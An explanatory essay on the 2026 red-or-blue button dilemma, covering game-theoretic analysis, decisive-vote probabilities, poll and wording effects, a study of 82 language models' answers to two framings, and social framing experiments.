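# Thought experiments that reduce a society to one binary choice, and what they show about real collective-action problems

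## What kind of thought experiment is this, and why is it disputed?

The button dilemma is a thought experiment in which every person on earth privately presses one of two buttons and the totals determine who lives. It is a binary-choice model, that is, a model or imagined case in which every member of a group picks one of two options and the totals determine the outcome. Philosophers and economists use such cases to think about collective-action problems, in which a group would do better if its members acted together, but each member may have reasons of their own to do otherwise. Overfishing and low election turnout are examples. The two most famous binary-choice models, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, have only two players each, while the button dilemma has about eight billion. Since April 2026 people have argued loudly about which button to press, and more quietly about whether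 the answer shows anything about real societies.

### The wording and its spread

The version most people have seen is a poll that Tim Urban, author of the blog Wait But Why, posted on X on 24 April 2026. Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question* preserves the text. Everyone in the world must vote privately by "pressing a red or blue button." If more than 50% of people press blue, "everyone survives." If less than 50% do, "only people who pressed the red button survive." Urban's rules do not cover an exact tie. *Sawtooth Problems*, a long analysis that appeared on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, counts a tie as a defeat for blue.

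Similar polls had circulated three years earlier. The earliest that Know Your Meme found was posted on 20 April 2023 by a Reddit user, who put the red rule more bluntly: if over half press red, everybody who pressed blue dies. That August an X user, lisatomic5, posted a version with pills instead of buttons and credited it to a twelve-year-old. Only the people answering that poll took part in the imagined vote, so every voter could at least read the question. Urban's vote includes the whole world. According to Pirate Wires' *Which Button Would You Press?* (2026), Urban later clarified that even toddlers would face the choice, alone in a private room and without help.

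Urban's post drew more than 22 million views in three days. The YouTube entertainer MrBeast put the question to his audience, and the online writer Aella tried it on users of her small social network, with permanent account bans in place of death. YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) put Urban's wording to a sample of American adults. Blue came out ahead in all of these polls.

People who chose red pointed out that anyone who presses red survives, and that nobody would die if everybody pressed it. People who chose blue answered that somebody is bound to press blue, by mistake or out of kindness, and that only a blue majority can save them. Each side tended to find its own answer obvious. Her Campus reported that TikTok users also criticized the thought experiment itself, objecting, for example, that children could not understand a question on which their lives depended.

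### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

Much of the argument uses terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two robbers whom police have arrested and put in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge.

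A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for a player. In the table below, the first number in each cell is prisoner A's payoff and the second is prisoner B's.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A confesses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 3 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. If B confesses, A gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Confessing is better for A whatever B does, so it is A's strictly dominant option, and the same reasoning holds for B. (A weakly dominant option never does worse and sometimes does better.) So both confess and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 2 each they would have got if both had stayed silent.

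Both confessing is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If only one prisoner switched to silence, that prisoner's payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, because either prisoner could raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by confessing.

The stag hunt has a different shape. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these typical payoffs:

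| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here neither option is dominant. A hunter does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one with the stag. The obstacle is doubt. If A thinks B will hunt stag with probability *p*, then going for the stag is worth 4*p* on average and the hare is worth 3, so the stag is the better bet only if *p* is above three quarters. (This sum needs payoffs that measure how much better one outcome is than another. The argument about the prisoners needed only a ranking.)

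The story behind the game comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which a hunter abandons his post in a deer hunt because a hare runs past. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, called it "a story that became a game" and noted that Rousseau left many details open, including a hare's value relative to a share of the deer. The story can support advice to hunt either animal, depending on the values assigned to them. If the hare is worth 1 instead of 3, the stag becomes the better bet once *p* exceeds one quarter.

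Dominance and equilibrium are easy to confuse. Steven Conway, a lecturer in games at Swinburne University, wrote in Open Forum's *Them or us?* that red leads to the Nash equilibrium, which he explained as the best choice for someone pursuing their own interests. That explanation fits a dominant option better. An equilibrium is a property of everybody's choices together, and a game can have several, as the stag hunt does, so finding one is not enough to determine what a player should do.

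A payoff can include anything the player cares about, but people tend to read payoffs as selfish, which also causes confusion. A prisoner who would rather serve ten years than betray a friend has different payoffs from those in the table above. In the comments under *Oooh, a provocative philosophical conundrum* (2026), a blog post on the button dilemma, one reader wrote that a person who presses red loses nothing. Another asked how that could be true if pressing red contributes to a vast number of deaths. The two readers disagree about which payoffs belong in the table, not about game theory.

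### From two players to a society

The prisoner's dilemma began as an experiment. In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row. They wanted to know whether real players would arrive at the equilibrium, which was to defect every time (the equivalent of always confessing). The players did not settle into that pattern. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, commented on a draft that behaviour over a hundred rounds did not show what would be rational in a single one. He was distinguishing a one-shot game, played once by people with no past or future together, from a repeated game, in which today's choice can affect tomorrow's. Albert Tucker added the prison story soon afterwards to make the game easier to understand for an audience of psychologists at Stanford.

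From the start, people wanted the game to be both a piece of reasoning and a guide to what people do. In *Some Experimental Games*, Flood (1958) reported six experiments and analyses of how well the theory matched actual behaviour, and suggested changes to the theory to improve the match.

The worry about large groups dates back at least to the eighteenth century, when David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued more generally that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it, since each may do better by letting others contribute. Olson's book and Garrett Hardin's 1968 article on overgrazed common land helped establish small games as models of whole societies.

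### Four simplifications

The button dilemma, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt all give each player two options, confine the choice to a single moment, prevent the players from communicating, and set rules that nobody in the story can change. Each of these features can affect the answer.

Limiting players to two options can change a game's result. If the prisoner's dilemma also let players sit out, and both received 1.5 whenever either did so, mutual defection, worth 1 each, would no longer be an equilibrium, because either player could gain by sitting out. The new option doesn't have to be good to have this effect, only better than mutual defection.

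Most shared problems unfold through repeated decisions, which a single moment of choice leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a lakeside householder whose fertiliser pollutes the water. She decides whether to use fertiliser every month, after seeing what her neighbours did and how the lake changed.

The prisoners sit in separate cells, but Urban specified only a private vote and did not rule out talking beforehand. Several readers of *Oooh, a provocative philosophical conundrum* noticed this. One thought that sixty seconds with the buttons would produce very different results from a year of worldwide discussion, and added that the year might end in nuclear war. People who argue about the dilemma may therefore be assuming different amounts of discussion before the vote.

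The rules don't let anybody in the story unplug the buttons, just as the prisoners cannot bargain with the prosecutor. Another reader of the same post said that whoever set up the scenario would be to blame for any deaths. In a real emergency, one of the first questions would be who was responsible, but the thought experiment doesn't include that question.

### Three uses, and the dispute

People use cases like these in three ways. The first is to deduce what follows from the assumptions. If the players in the prisoners' table choose whatever ranks higher for them, both confess, and no experiment could show otherwise. The second is to judge what somebody morally ought to do. The third is to explain or predict what real groups do. Philosophy Talk's *What Is Game Theory?* touches on the gap between advice and explanation. It describes the theory as a set of techniques for working out how people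 should choose, then asks whether a mathematical model can explain the decisions of people who are not exactly rational.

Kreuder (2026), in *Pressing the Button*, separates deduction from moral judgement. Red secures the presser's own survival and is compatible with everybody living, so Kreuder considers it the rational choice for someone looking after themselves. For Kreuder, whether morality still demands blue is a separate question, and moral philosophers have plenty to say about how much risk a person must accept for strangers.

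People online mixed these uses, sometimes within one post. An X user called Fat_Electrician began by deducing that if everyone presses red, everyone lives, because red guarantees survival. The user then judged that anyone pressing blue must be a fool, suicidal, or determined to rescue such people, and ended by treating the blue vote as a symptom of how society keeps sacrificing itself for its least capable members. The deduction is sound, but the final claim needs evidence about society, which the deduction doesn't provide.

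The dispute is about which of these uses still work despite the four simplifications. Deduction clearly does, because the simplifications are among its assumptions. It is harder to say whether moral judgement and explanation do.

Defenders say the case is useful because it leaves out so much. *Sawtooth Problems* tells readers to set aside questions about children or blind voters, just as someone discussing the trolley problem should not ask whether the five people on the track are terrorists. Its author believes that, without these distractions, the dilemma shows something fundamental about coordination that political arguments usually obscure. *Red vs Blue*, another LessWrong post, compares the dilemma to the frictionless spheres of a physics exercise, but its author thinks the real world is much messier and adds some of the missing detail in a story about a clan deciding whether to march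 against its enemies. One reader who had favoured blue in the bare version leaned towards red after reading the story, and wondered whether the original had left out too much to have a right answer.

*Oooh, a provocative philosophical conundrum* argues that cooperation wins in the long run, and objects that the dilemma "compresses a billion incremental decisions into one final, immediate commitment". A poster in *Red button or blue button dilemma*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, made the related complaint that people stay loyal to a society largely because it has kept them fed and safe, and that a one-off game with no history leaves this out.

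People also disagree about which real problems the thought experiment fits. One commenter on the blog post proposed climate change, with red as looking after oneself and blue as joining the common effort. Another objected that burning fossil fuel protects nobody, since whoever burns it breathes the same air and faces the same failed harvests as everyone else. Pressing red, by contrast, guarantees the presser's survival. If the objection is right, a person's choice of button is poor evidence of what they would do about their emissions.

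## What follows from the rules of the button dilemma alone?

Red guarantees the presser's survival, and both sides in the argument accept this. They disagree about how much else follows. Shrinking the electorate from eight billion to 101 keeps the counts small and, because 101 is odd, rules out a tie. Blue then needs 51 presses. We can start with one voter, Ana, and assume for now that she cares only about staying alive.

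### A voter who only wants to survive

What happens depends on Ana's press and on how many of the other 100 press blue.

| Others pressing blue | If Ana presses blue | If Ana presses red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | Blue loses. Ana dies, and so do the others who pressed blue. | Blue loses. Ana lives, and the others who pressed blue die. |
| Exactly 50 | Blue wins with 51. Everyone lives. | Blue loses with 50. Ana lives, and those 50 die. |
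| 51 to 100 | Blue wins. Everyone lives. | Blue wins. Everyone lives. |

Red keeps Ana alive in every row, while blue keeps her alive only if at least 50 others press it too, so red is weakly dominant for her. Unlike confessing in the prisoner's dilemma, red isn't strictly dominant, because if Ana knew that 70 others would press blue, she would have no selfish reason to prefer either button.

Now suppose all 101 voters are like Ana. If nobody presses blue, everybody lives, and no one can do better by switching. The same is true whenever blue has a majority. But if between 1 and 50 people press blue, they all die, and any one of them could have lived by pressing red, so none of those outcomes is a Nash equilibrium. Of the 102 possible blue totals, 52 are equilibria, namely zero and every total from 51 to 101. Conway wrote in Open Forum that red leads to "the Nash equilibrium", but everyone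 pressing red is one of 52.

With exactly 51 blue presses, the outcome is an equilibrium because a purely selfish voter gains nothing by switching from blue to red. Equilibria like this one look fragile, though, because any one blue presser could switch and survive, leaving the other 50 to die.

*Unrewarded Cooperation* (Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov, 2025) starts from the 2023 poll about pills and analyses the same structure, then reports an experiment in which groups of seven played it for money. The paper adds equilibria that involve chance, such as one where a single player picks at random and the rest press blue. But in any equilibrium, a selfish player might press blue only if certain that blue will win. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, red is worth 1 and blue is worth the probability that blue wins, so any doubt makes red better.

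### Neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt

The button dilemma is easiest to compare with the two classic games when there are two players. *Sawtooth Problems* describes a version in which the voters are you and your best friend, so blue wins only if you both press it.

| | B presses blue | B presses red |
|---|---|---|
| **A presses blue** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **A presses red** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

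In the prisoner's dilemma, self-interest leads both players to an outcome that both like less than mutual silence. In the button dilemma, it leads both to press red, and both live, which is the best result the game offers. Players also gain nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner. A prisoner who confesses while the other stays silent gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2, but someone who presses red when blue wins survives, just as the blue pressers do.

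The stag hunt is a closer match. Konovalov and colleagues describe their game as a many-player version in which the stag is worth no more than the hare. If the stag is worth 4 and the hare 3, a hunter does better to hunt the stag only if he is more than three quarters sure that his partner will too. If both are worth 3, he needs to be completely sure, and even then he gains nothing over hunting the hare.

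So if all the voters are selfish and nobody makes a mistake, there is hardly a collective-action problem, because everyone presses red and survives. A problem arises when some people press blue anyway, or when voters care what happens to each other.

### Allowing for mistakes

When a game has many equilibria, game theorists have ways to narrow them down. One is trembling-hand perfection, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975. It keeps only the equilibria that would still hold if every player had a tiny chance of doing something other than what they intended.

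Suppose 60 of the 101 voters intend to press blue, and each voter's hand slips once in a thousand presses. The chance of enough slips to defeat blue is less than one in a billion billion, but a selfish blue presser can still avoid that risk by switching to red. Everyone who intended to press blue has the same reason to switch, so the blue majority fails the test. Unanimous red passes because red is still the safest button for each voter, however often the others slip. Konovalov and colleagues therefore say that such refinements support universal red as the most intuitive outcome.

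The test is of limited use here. It rejects the blue majority over a risk that no real person would notice, and it ignores what slips do to the people who make them. Unanimous red is the only equilibrium that passes the test, but it is also the one in which mistakes are fatal. If eight billion people all intend to press red and one in a thousand slips, about eight million press blue by accident and die. If 60% intend to press blue, the same rate of slipping kills nobody. Some accidental blue presses are practically certain in Urban's vote because it includes everyone in the world.

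### Caring about other people

Concern for others changes the two-player game. If both friends value both lives equally, each counts two lives saved when they press the same colour and one when they don't. Red is then no longer dominant, and each wants to match the other, which is why *Sawtooth Problems* calls this version close to a pure coordination game. If both pick at random, there is a 50% chance that one of them dies.

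With 101 voters, Ana's concern for others matters only in the row where exactly 50 of the other 100 voters press blue. Her choice is pivotal there because it decides whether blue reaches the threshold, and pressing blue saves 50 people. In the row above, the other blue pressers die whatever she does, and in the row below, nobody dies.

Suppose Ana has no idea how many of the others will press blue and treats every count from 0 to 100 as equally likely. Fifty of those 101 counts are below 50, so pressing blue gives her a 50/101 chance of dying, just under a half. Her press saves 50 other people if the count is exactly 50, which has a 1/101 chance, so on average it saves 50 × 1/101 = 50/101 of another life. The two figures are equal, so she has no reason to prefer either button if she values a stranger's life exactly as much as her own, and she should press red if she values her own even slightly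 more.

The general rule is that Ana should press blue if

*w* × 50 × P(exactly 50 others press blue) > P(fewer than 50 others press blue),

where *w* is the value she puts on a stranger's life as a multiple of her own, and P stands for probability. The table shows how much her expectations matter. In the second and third rows, she treats all counts from 0 to 49 as equally likely to each other, and likewise all counts from 50 to 100.

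| What Ana expects | Risk to her from pressing blue | Others saved on average | Value of *w* at which blue breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every count equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 90% chance that 50 or more others press blue | 0.10 | 0.88 | about 1/9 |
| 10% chance that 50 or more others press blue | 0.90 | 0.10 | about 9 |

An optimist who values a stranger's life at a fifth of her own should press blue, while a pessimist who values strangers' lives as much as her own should press red. An onlooker who saw only their choices could easily and wrongly conclude that the optimist was kinder.

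Konovalov and colleagues work out the same trade-off for their groups of seven. In the simplest version of their model, if a player expects each of the others to cooperate with a probability of 0.7, cooperating is worthwhile as long as the player values other people's money at least about an eighth as much as their own. A player who expects more cooperation needs less concern for others for cooperating to be worthwhile.

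### Eight billion voters

The chance that a single press among eight billion decides the outcome depends on how the other voters make up their minds. Kreuder calls such a deciding press "a near statistical impossibility", and if that is right, none of this may matter at full scale.

The simplest assumption is that each of the other voters tosses a fair coin. The chance of a tie is then the number of ways they can split evenly divided by the number of ways they can vote. For a large number of voters *N*, this is very close to √(2/(π*N*)). *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) derives this, following an argument by Penrose. For eight billion voters, the chance is about 9 in a million. Since Ana's vote in a tie would decide whether some 4 billion people live, pressing blue saves about 36,000 people on average, at a one-in-two risk to her own life. On those numbers, she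 would have to be extremely selfish to press red.

Now suppose each of the others presses blue with a known probability of 51%. The expected blue total is then 80 million above half, and random variation typically moves it by only about 45,000. The chance of a tie is so small that, written as a decimal, it begins with roughly 695,000 zeros after the point. Even with 4 billion lives depending on a tie-breaking press, Ana can't expect to save anyone by pressing blue. She runs practically no risk by pressing it, because blue is practically certain to win. At a known 49%, a tie is just as unlikely, and she is practically certain to die if she presses blue.

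A shift of one percentage point either way has turned an overwhelming case for blue into no case at all, or made pressing blue suicidal. This happens because the calculations assume we know exactly how likely people are to press blue, and nobody knows that. If everyone tossed a fair coin, then 19 times out of 20 the blue total would fall within about 90,000 of exactly 4 billion. *Casting the Decisive Vote*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes the same problem in estimates for real elections. One well-known estimate of a voter's chance of being decisive is roughly 1 in the square root of the number of voters. Another, for an American presidential election, is something like 1 in 10^2,659. Both come from the same model of random voting, but the first assumes each voter is equally likely to choose either side, while the second assumes a slight lean to one side.

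Ord also gives a counterexample to the tiny estimate. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had 2,461,708 voters, came down to a single vote. He concludes that a sensible estimate must allow for uncertainty about the lean, which puts the chance of a decisive vote at roughly one divided by the number of voters.

The same correction works for the buttons. Suppose Ana thinks the blue share could be anything from 40% to 60%, with every value equally likely. That range contains about 1.6 billion possible totals, so the chance of a tie is about 1 in 1.6 billion. With 4 billion lives depending on a tie, pressing blue saves 2.5 people on average, at a one-in-two risk to herself. If she thinks the share could be anything from 0 to 100%, she saves half a person on average at the same risk, which is the same one-for-one exchange as in the small electorate. Adding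 voters makes a tie less likely but puts more lives at stake when one happens, and the two effects cancel out as long as her uncertainty is about the *share* of blue presses.

Ord's essay also gives a minimum for the chance of casting the decisive vote. If a voter's expectations about the vote share have a single peak, that chance is at least twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters. Suppose Ana gives red a 30% chance of winning. Then pressing blue carries a 30% risk of death and saves at least 0.3 other lives on average. The two figures also match for any other chance she gives red, as long as she thinks blue is likelier to win. So if she values strangers' lives as much as her own, she does at least as well by pressing blue. The minimum doesn't settle the matter if she thinks red is likelier to win, or if she expects a landslide but doesn't know which way.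 In the landslide case, her expectations have two peaks and may leave very little probability in between.

### Moving the threshold

The dilemma could use a threshold other than 50%. Whatever the threshold, the most people die when blue just misses it, because blue pressers die only if blue falls short. A near miss kills about 4 billion people at a 50% threshold, about 80 million at 1%, and about 6.4 billion at 80%, which leaves 1.6 billion alive.

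*Sawtooth Problems* compares Urban's poll, in which 57.9% chose blue, with one in which Aella set the threshold at 80% and 66.5% chose blue. Everyone would have survived Urban's vote. In Aella's, a larger blue share would have left only 33.5% alive. (The polls had different audiences, so the comparison doesn't show that a higher threshold attracts people to blue.)

Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% doesn't change which button a selfish voter should press. Red is still weakly dominant, although there are fewer equilibria. With 101 voters, the only ones left have either no blue presses or at least 81. If Ana cares about others and thinks every possible number of blue presses among them is equally likely, pressing blue now carries an 80/101 risk of death and saves 80/101 of another life on average. Both figures are higher than before, but they are still equal. The threshold affects her choice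 much more if she has a definite expectation. If she expects around 58% to press blue, a 50% threshold makes blue look fairly safe, while an 80% threshold makes it look likely to kill her.

### What the rules leave open

The rules alone determine who dies at each vote total, which button is dominant for a selfish voter, which outcomes are equilibria, and how much a pivotal press is worth. To choose a button, a voter also needs a probability for each blue total and a value for other people's lives. Urban's story provides neither, and the strongest arguments for each button depend on assumptions about both.

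The strongest argument for red allows that strangers' lives matter. Ana's press will almost certainly make no difference to them, but pressing blue may well kill her, and anyone who depends on her would suffer too. In setting out the case for red, Kreuder appeals to Aristotle's idea of virtue as a mean between extremes. It would be cowardly to stand by while a thief takes an old woman's purse, but reckless to charge at him once he has drawn a gun. Pressing blue may be reckless in the same way. Kreuder also considers Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who must rescue a child drowning in a pond, even if it ruins their shoes. It doesn't follow that the passer-by must risk death. Pressing blue may be supererogatory, meaning admirable but beyond what duty requires.

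The reply, which Kreuder also gives, is that a large number of voters makes a decisive press unlikely but also means that it would save many lives. If Ana expects a blue share between 40% and 60%, pressing blue saves an average of five other people for every time it kills her. So the small chance of being decisive can't by itself be a reason to press red. The point about duty is harder to answer, because many people think that nobody is obliged to die for five strangers, and a calculation of expected deaths can't show that they are wrong.

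Supporters of blue also have a strong argument. Somebody is bound to press blue, so a unanimous red vote won't happen. The only realistic way for everyone to survive is a blue majority, which is possible even if billions of people press red. Anyone who wants everyone to live should therefore press blue.

This is a good argument about what the group should do, but Ana controls only one press. Her calculation already includes the people who press blue by accident, since they are among those she might save. If blue is going to fall short, pressing it adds her death to theirs. Campaigning carries the same risk, because each person she persuades to press blue adds another death unless the total passes the threshold.

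A supporter of blue might answer that people who think like Ana will tend to choose as she does. *Sawtooth Problems* suggests that blue could win even at a 99% threshold if enough people followed functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Causal decision theorists reject this because Ana's press doesn't cause anyone else's. Even if Ana accepts it, she needs to know how many people reason as she does. Suppose ten of the 101 voters press blue by accident, Ana belongs to a separate group who all reason alike, and everyone else presses red. With 60 people in her group, everyone lives if the group presses blue, and ten people die if it presses red. With only 30, pressing blue raises the number of deaths from ten to 40.

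## How much do people's answers depend on the wording?

Ana's best choice depends on how many other people she expects to press blue, and she can't work that out from the rules. She could look at the polls, where blue usually wins. Know Your Meme lists the counts for the three large online polls, and YouGov provides a fourth from a sample chosen to resemble American adults.

| Poll | Who answered | Answers | Chose blue |
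|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, April 2023 | Reddit users | about 3,700 | about 70% |
| Pills, August 2023 | X users | 68,774 | 64.9% |
| Urban's buttons, April 2026 | X users | over 95,500 | 57.9% |
| Urban's wording, May 2026 | American adults | 562 | 64% (17% not sure) |

(The Reddit row leaves out roughly 300 people who only wanted to see the results.)

Comparing two of these polls reveals very little about the effect of their wording. The Reddit poll was the bluntest about blue voters dying, yet it has the largest blue share in the table. Aella's 80% threshold made blue more dangerous, yet 66.5% chose it. But nobody assigned people to these polls at random, and the audience alone can change the result a lot. Voices of Winchester's *red vs blue button brought to wt* found that students at one school split almost evenly, with 50.5% for blue. A poster in *Culture War Roundup for the week of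 August 14, 2023* (2023), a discussion thread on the forum The Motte, reported that another online community had answered the pill question 90 to 10 in favour of red.

### Changing only the colours

In the United States, blue is the colour of the Democratic Party and red of the Republicans. One commenter in the Motte thread bet that 99% of the result came from people confusing the pills with the parties, and asked someone to run the poll with the colours reversed.

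YouGov ran something close to that between 1 and 5 May 2026. It surveyed 1,112 adults from its opt-in panel and gave a random half Urban's wording. The other half read the same text with yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red.

| | Red and blue (562 people) | Purple and yellow (550 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative button | 64% | 62% |
| Safe button | 19% | 24% |
| Not sure | 17% | 14% |

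YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.9 percentage points for the whole sample. For a difference between its two halves the margin is about 8 points, so chance could easily have produced both the two-point drop in cooperation and the five-point rise in the safe choice. The commenter would have lost the bet. (When Konovalov and colleagues replaced the colours with a circle and a triangle, in a game for real money, 68% of players still cooperated in the first round.)

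The totals could still mask a party effect if blue attracted Democrats and put off Republicans by similar amounts. Among Republicans, 49% chose the cooperative button when it was blue and 63% when it was yellow. This 14-point gap is about the same size as its margin of error, given YouGov's weighting and groups of only 155 and 164 people.

Few Republicans seem to have switched sides because of the colours. The share choosing the safe button was 32% when it was red and 29% when it was purple, while the share who were not sure fell from 18% to 8%. If the colours had any effect, they mostly made some Republicans hesitate over blue. Democrats hardly changed (75% for blue, 73% for yellow). Independents moved 14 points in the opposite direction from Republicans, from 66% for blue to 52% for yellow, which party colours don't obviously explain. Comparing this many subgroups will often produce a couple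 of large gaps by chance.

### Two prompts for 82 language models

YouGov changed only the colour words, but Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, rewrote the whole question. They gave two versions to 82 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and asked each model each version 20 times. The models chose the cooperative option over the safe one in 4.3% of trials with the first version and 68.8% with the second.

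A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording when the rules and outcomes stay the same. Wang and Zhang include a table meant to verify that their two prompts have the same rules and outcomes, but the prompts are less alike than the table makes them appear.

The first prompt said that every living human must choose A or B. The model would survive if it chose A, and would die if it chose B and fewer than 50% of people did the same. The prompt didn't say what would happen to anyone else. A reader can infer that the same rule applies to everybody, so one more vote for B might save the other people who chose it, but the text doesn't mention saving anyone.

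In the second prompt, people who choose B die if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. This time the benefit to the group is explicit, but the reader has to infer that A is always safe. The second prompt also doesn't cover an exact tie. In the first, people who choose B survive a tie, because 50% is not less than 50%. Wang and Zhang's table counts a tie as a success for B in both prompts.

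The tie hardly matters with billions of voters, but the missing sentences probably do. A quick reader of the first prompt sees a safe option and a dangerous one with no stated advantage, and will naturally take the safe one. So part of the 64.5-point gap may come from what each prompt leaves out, and the effect of giving people different information is not strictly a framing effect. This weakens the study's internal validity, meaning how well it tests what it was designed to test.

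Refusals affect the figures too. Some models declined to choose or gave an unusable answer, in 98 of the 1,640 trials with the first prompt and 166 of the 1,640 with the second. Wang and Zhang kept these trials in the total. Excluding them raises the shares choosing B to 4.5% and 76.5% and widens the gap. The effect on a single family of models can be large. Anthropic's Claude models are listed at 71.4% for B under the second prompt, but they gave no usable answer in 80 of their 280 trials and chose B in all the others.

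The 20 repetitions also add less evidence than they seem to. Wang and Zhang set the models' randomness very low, so a model tends to give the same answer when asked the same question again. The sample is therefore closer to 82 separate decisions than to 1,640.

Even so, the gap between the two prompts is too wide to put down to chance, and it varied between model families. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's moved only from 25% to 35%. An exploratory comparison in the appendix separates trials by whether the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. Under the second prompt, 81% of trials without written reasoning ended in B, against 25% of trials with it. Under the first prompt, the figures were 5% and 0.3%. The gap was therefore about 76 percentage points without reasoning and 25 with it, because the models that reasoned mostly took the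 safe option under both prompts. The two groups contained different models, so reasoning may not be the cause of the smaller gap.

None of this measures how people would respond to the two prompts. For people, the evidence on thorough rewordings comes mostly from arguments online.

### Blenders, life vests and a button marked PEACE

The best-known rewording, which the Motte thread quotes from an online writer called Roko, dates from the first wave of the debate. Everyone can either do nothing and live, or walk into a room that is a human blender. Those who walk in die unless they make up at least 50% of people, in which case the blender overloads and everyone survives. The poster who quoted it thought that only an extraordinarily stupid person would walk in, and that blue voters were therefore making the same mistake with the pills.

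A person can understand the rules and still answer differently when the choice involves a blender. A LessWrong writer who confidently pressed blue in Urban's version refused to step into the blender, despite seeing that the two choices had the same structure, and described feeling like a hypocrite.

Roko's blender version has the same outcomes as Urban's buttons, except in a tie. But the case for blue relied on the claim that somebody is bound to press it by accident, and that claim is weaker for the blender. A toddler alone with two coloured buttons might press either, but very few people would wander into a blender by mistake or believe that everybody else was about to climb in. Fewer people would therefore probably need saving in Roko's version.

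Other contributors to the Motte thread invented their own versions. In one, plane crash survivors are floating in the sea, each with a life vest. If more than half give up their vests to build a raft, the raft will carry everyone without a vest. Nobody lacks a vest until people start giving them up, so the raft seems pointless. In another, an army is about to attack a village and will kill only those who stand in its way, but it will call off the attack if enough villagers turn out to defend the village. Here staying at home looks much less admirable, especially if some neighbours are certain to fight.

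A commenter in *ten variations on red pill blue pill*, a LessWrong discussion, reworded the problem to favour blue even more. A mad scientist offers his captives a yellow button labelled KILL and a green one labelled PEACE. Each press of KILL adds one to a counter and gives the presser a sticker. If the counter reaches half the number of captives, he murders everyone without a sticker. The yellow button has the same effect as the original red one, but pressing it now feels like taking part in a murder.

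The same commenter's second puzzle was meant to make the cooperative choice look absurd by labelling a button DEATH and having it inject a poison capsule. As first written, the capsules killed people if *more* than half had pressed the button, which reverses the original rule. Another reader assumed this was a slip. The KILL button was also flawed, because its counter recorded presses and one captive could press it many times. Writing a vivid new version of the dilemma without changing the rules is hard, and an author who doesn't notice a changed rule will attribute its effect to the wording.

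### One game, two names

Experimenters avoid this problem by keeping the instructions the same and changing only the name of the game. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had pairs of people play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, which they called the "Wall Street Game" for some pairs and the "Community Game" for others. The players were American college students and, in a second experiment, Israeli pilots and their instructors. According to the literature review in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), the cooperation rate was 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name.

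That figure comes from 48 players, and later results are much less consistent. The table lists the review's comparisons between a communal name and a commercial or official one. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally.

| Year | Game | Names compared | Players | Difference in cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
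| 2004 | Prisoner's dilemma | Community, Wall Street | 48 | +34.6 points |
| 2009 | Public goods | Community, Stock Exchange | 93 | −0.5 |
| 2012 | Prisoner's dilemma | Community, Stock Market | 448 | +18.5 |
| 2014 | Public goods | Teamwork, Paying Taxes | 528 | +8.7 |
| 2015 | Prisoner's dilemma | Community, Banker | 52 | −8.9 |
| 2020 | Prisoner's dilemma | Community, Stock Exchange | 204 | +10.7 |

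The two larger prisoner's dilemma experiments, from 2012 and 2020, support a wording effect of perhaps 10 to 20 points, well below the original estimate. The evidence for such an effect in public goods games is weak.

A game's name could affect cooperation by changing players' preferences, for instance by making them feel more generous, or by changing their beliefs about what the other player will do. Those beliefs would not matter to a purely selfish prisoner, who does better by confessing whatever the other prisoner does. But many people want to cooperate if their partner does and defect otherwise. For them the prisoner's dilemma works like a stag hunt, so a hint about their partner's intentions is useful.

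Ellingsen and colleagues, who ran the 2012 experiment, tried to separate the two explanations by having players move one after the other, so the second player didn't have to guess what the first had done. If "Community" made people more generous, it should still have raised cooperation, but the effect vanished. It also vanished when only one of the two players controlled their own move. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011), in *Do People Care about Social Context?*, removed the partner's choice by using a dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports that they found giving did not depend on such labels.

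*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports the opposite effect in a repeated game with leaders and followers, where players contributed significantly more under the Wall Street name. The difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for what players expected of each other and what they thought others expected of them. The reversal is easier to explain if the name changes people's expectations than if it simply makes them kinder. However, people who have decided to cooperate often assume that others will too, so their stated beliefs may partly reflect their own preferences, and adjusting for beliefs can also remove some of the effect of preferences.

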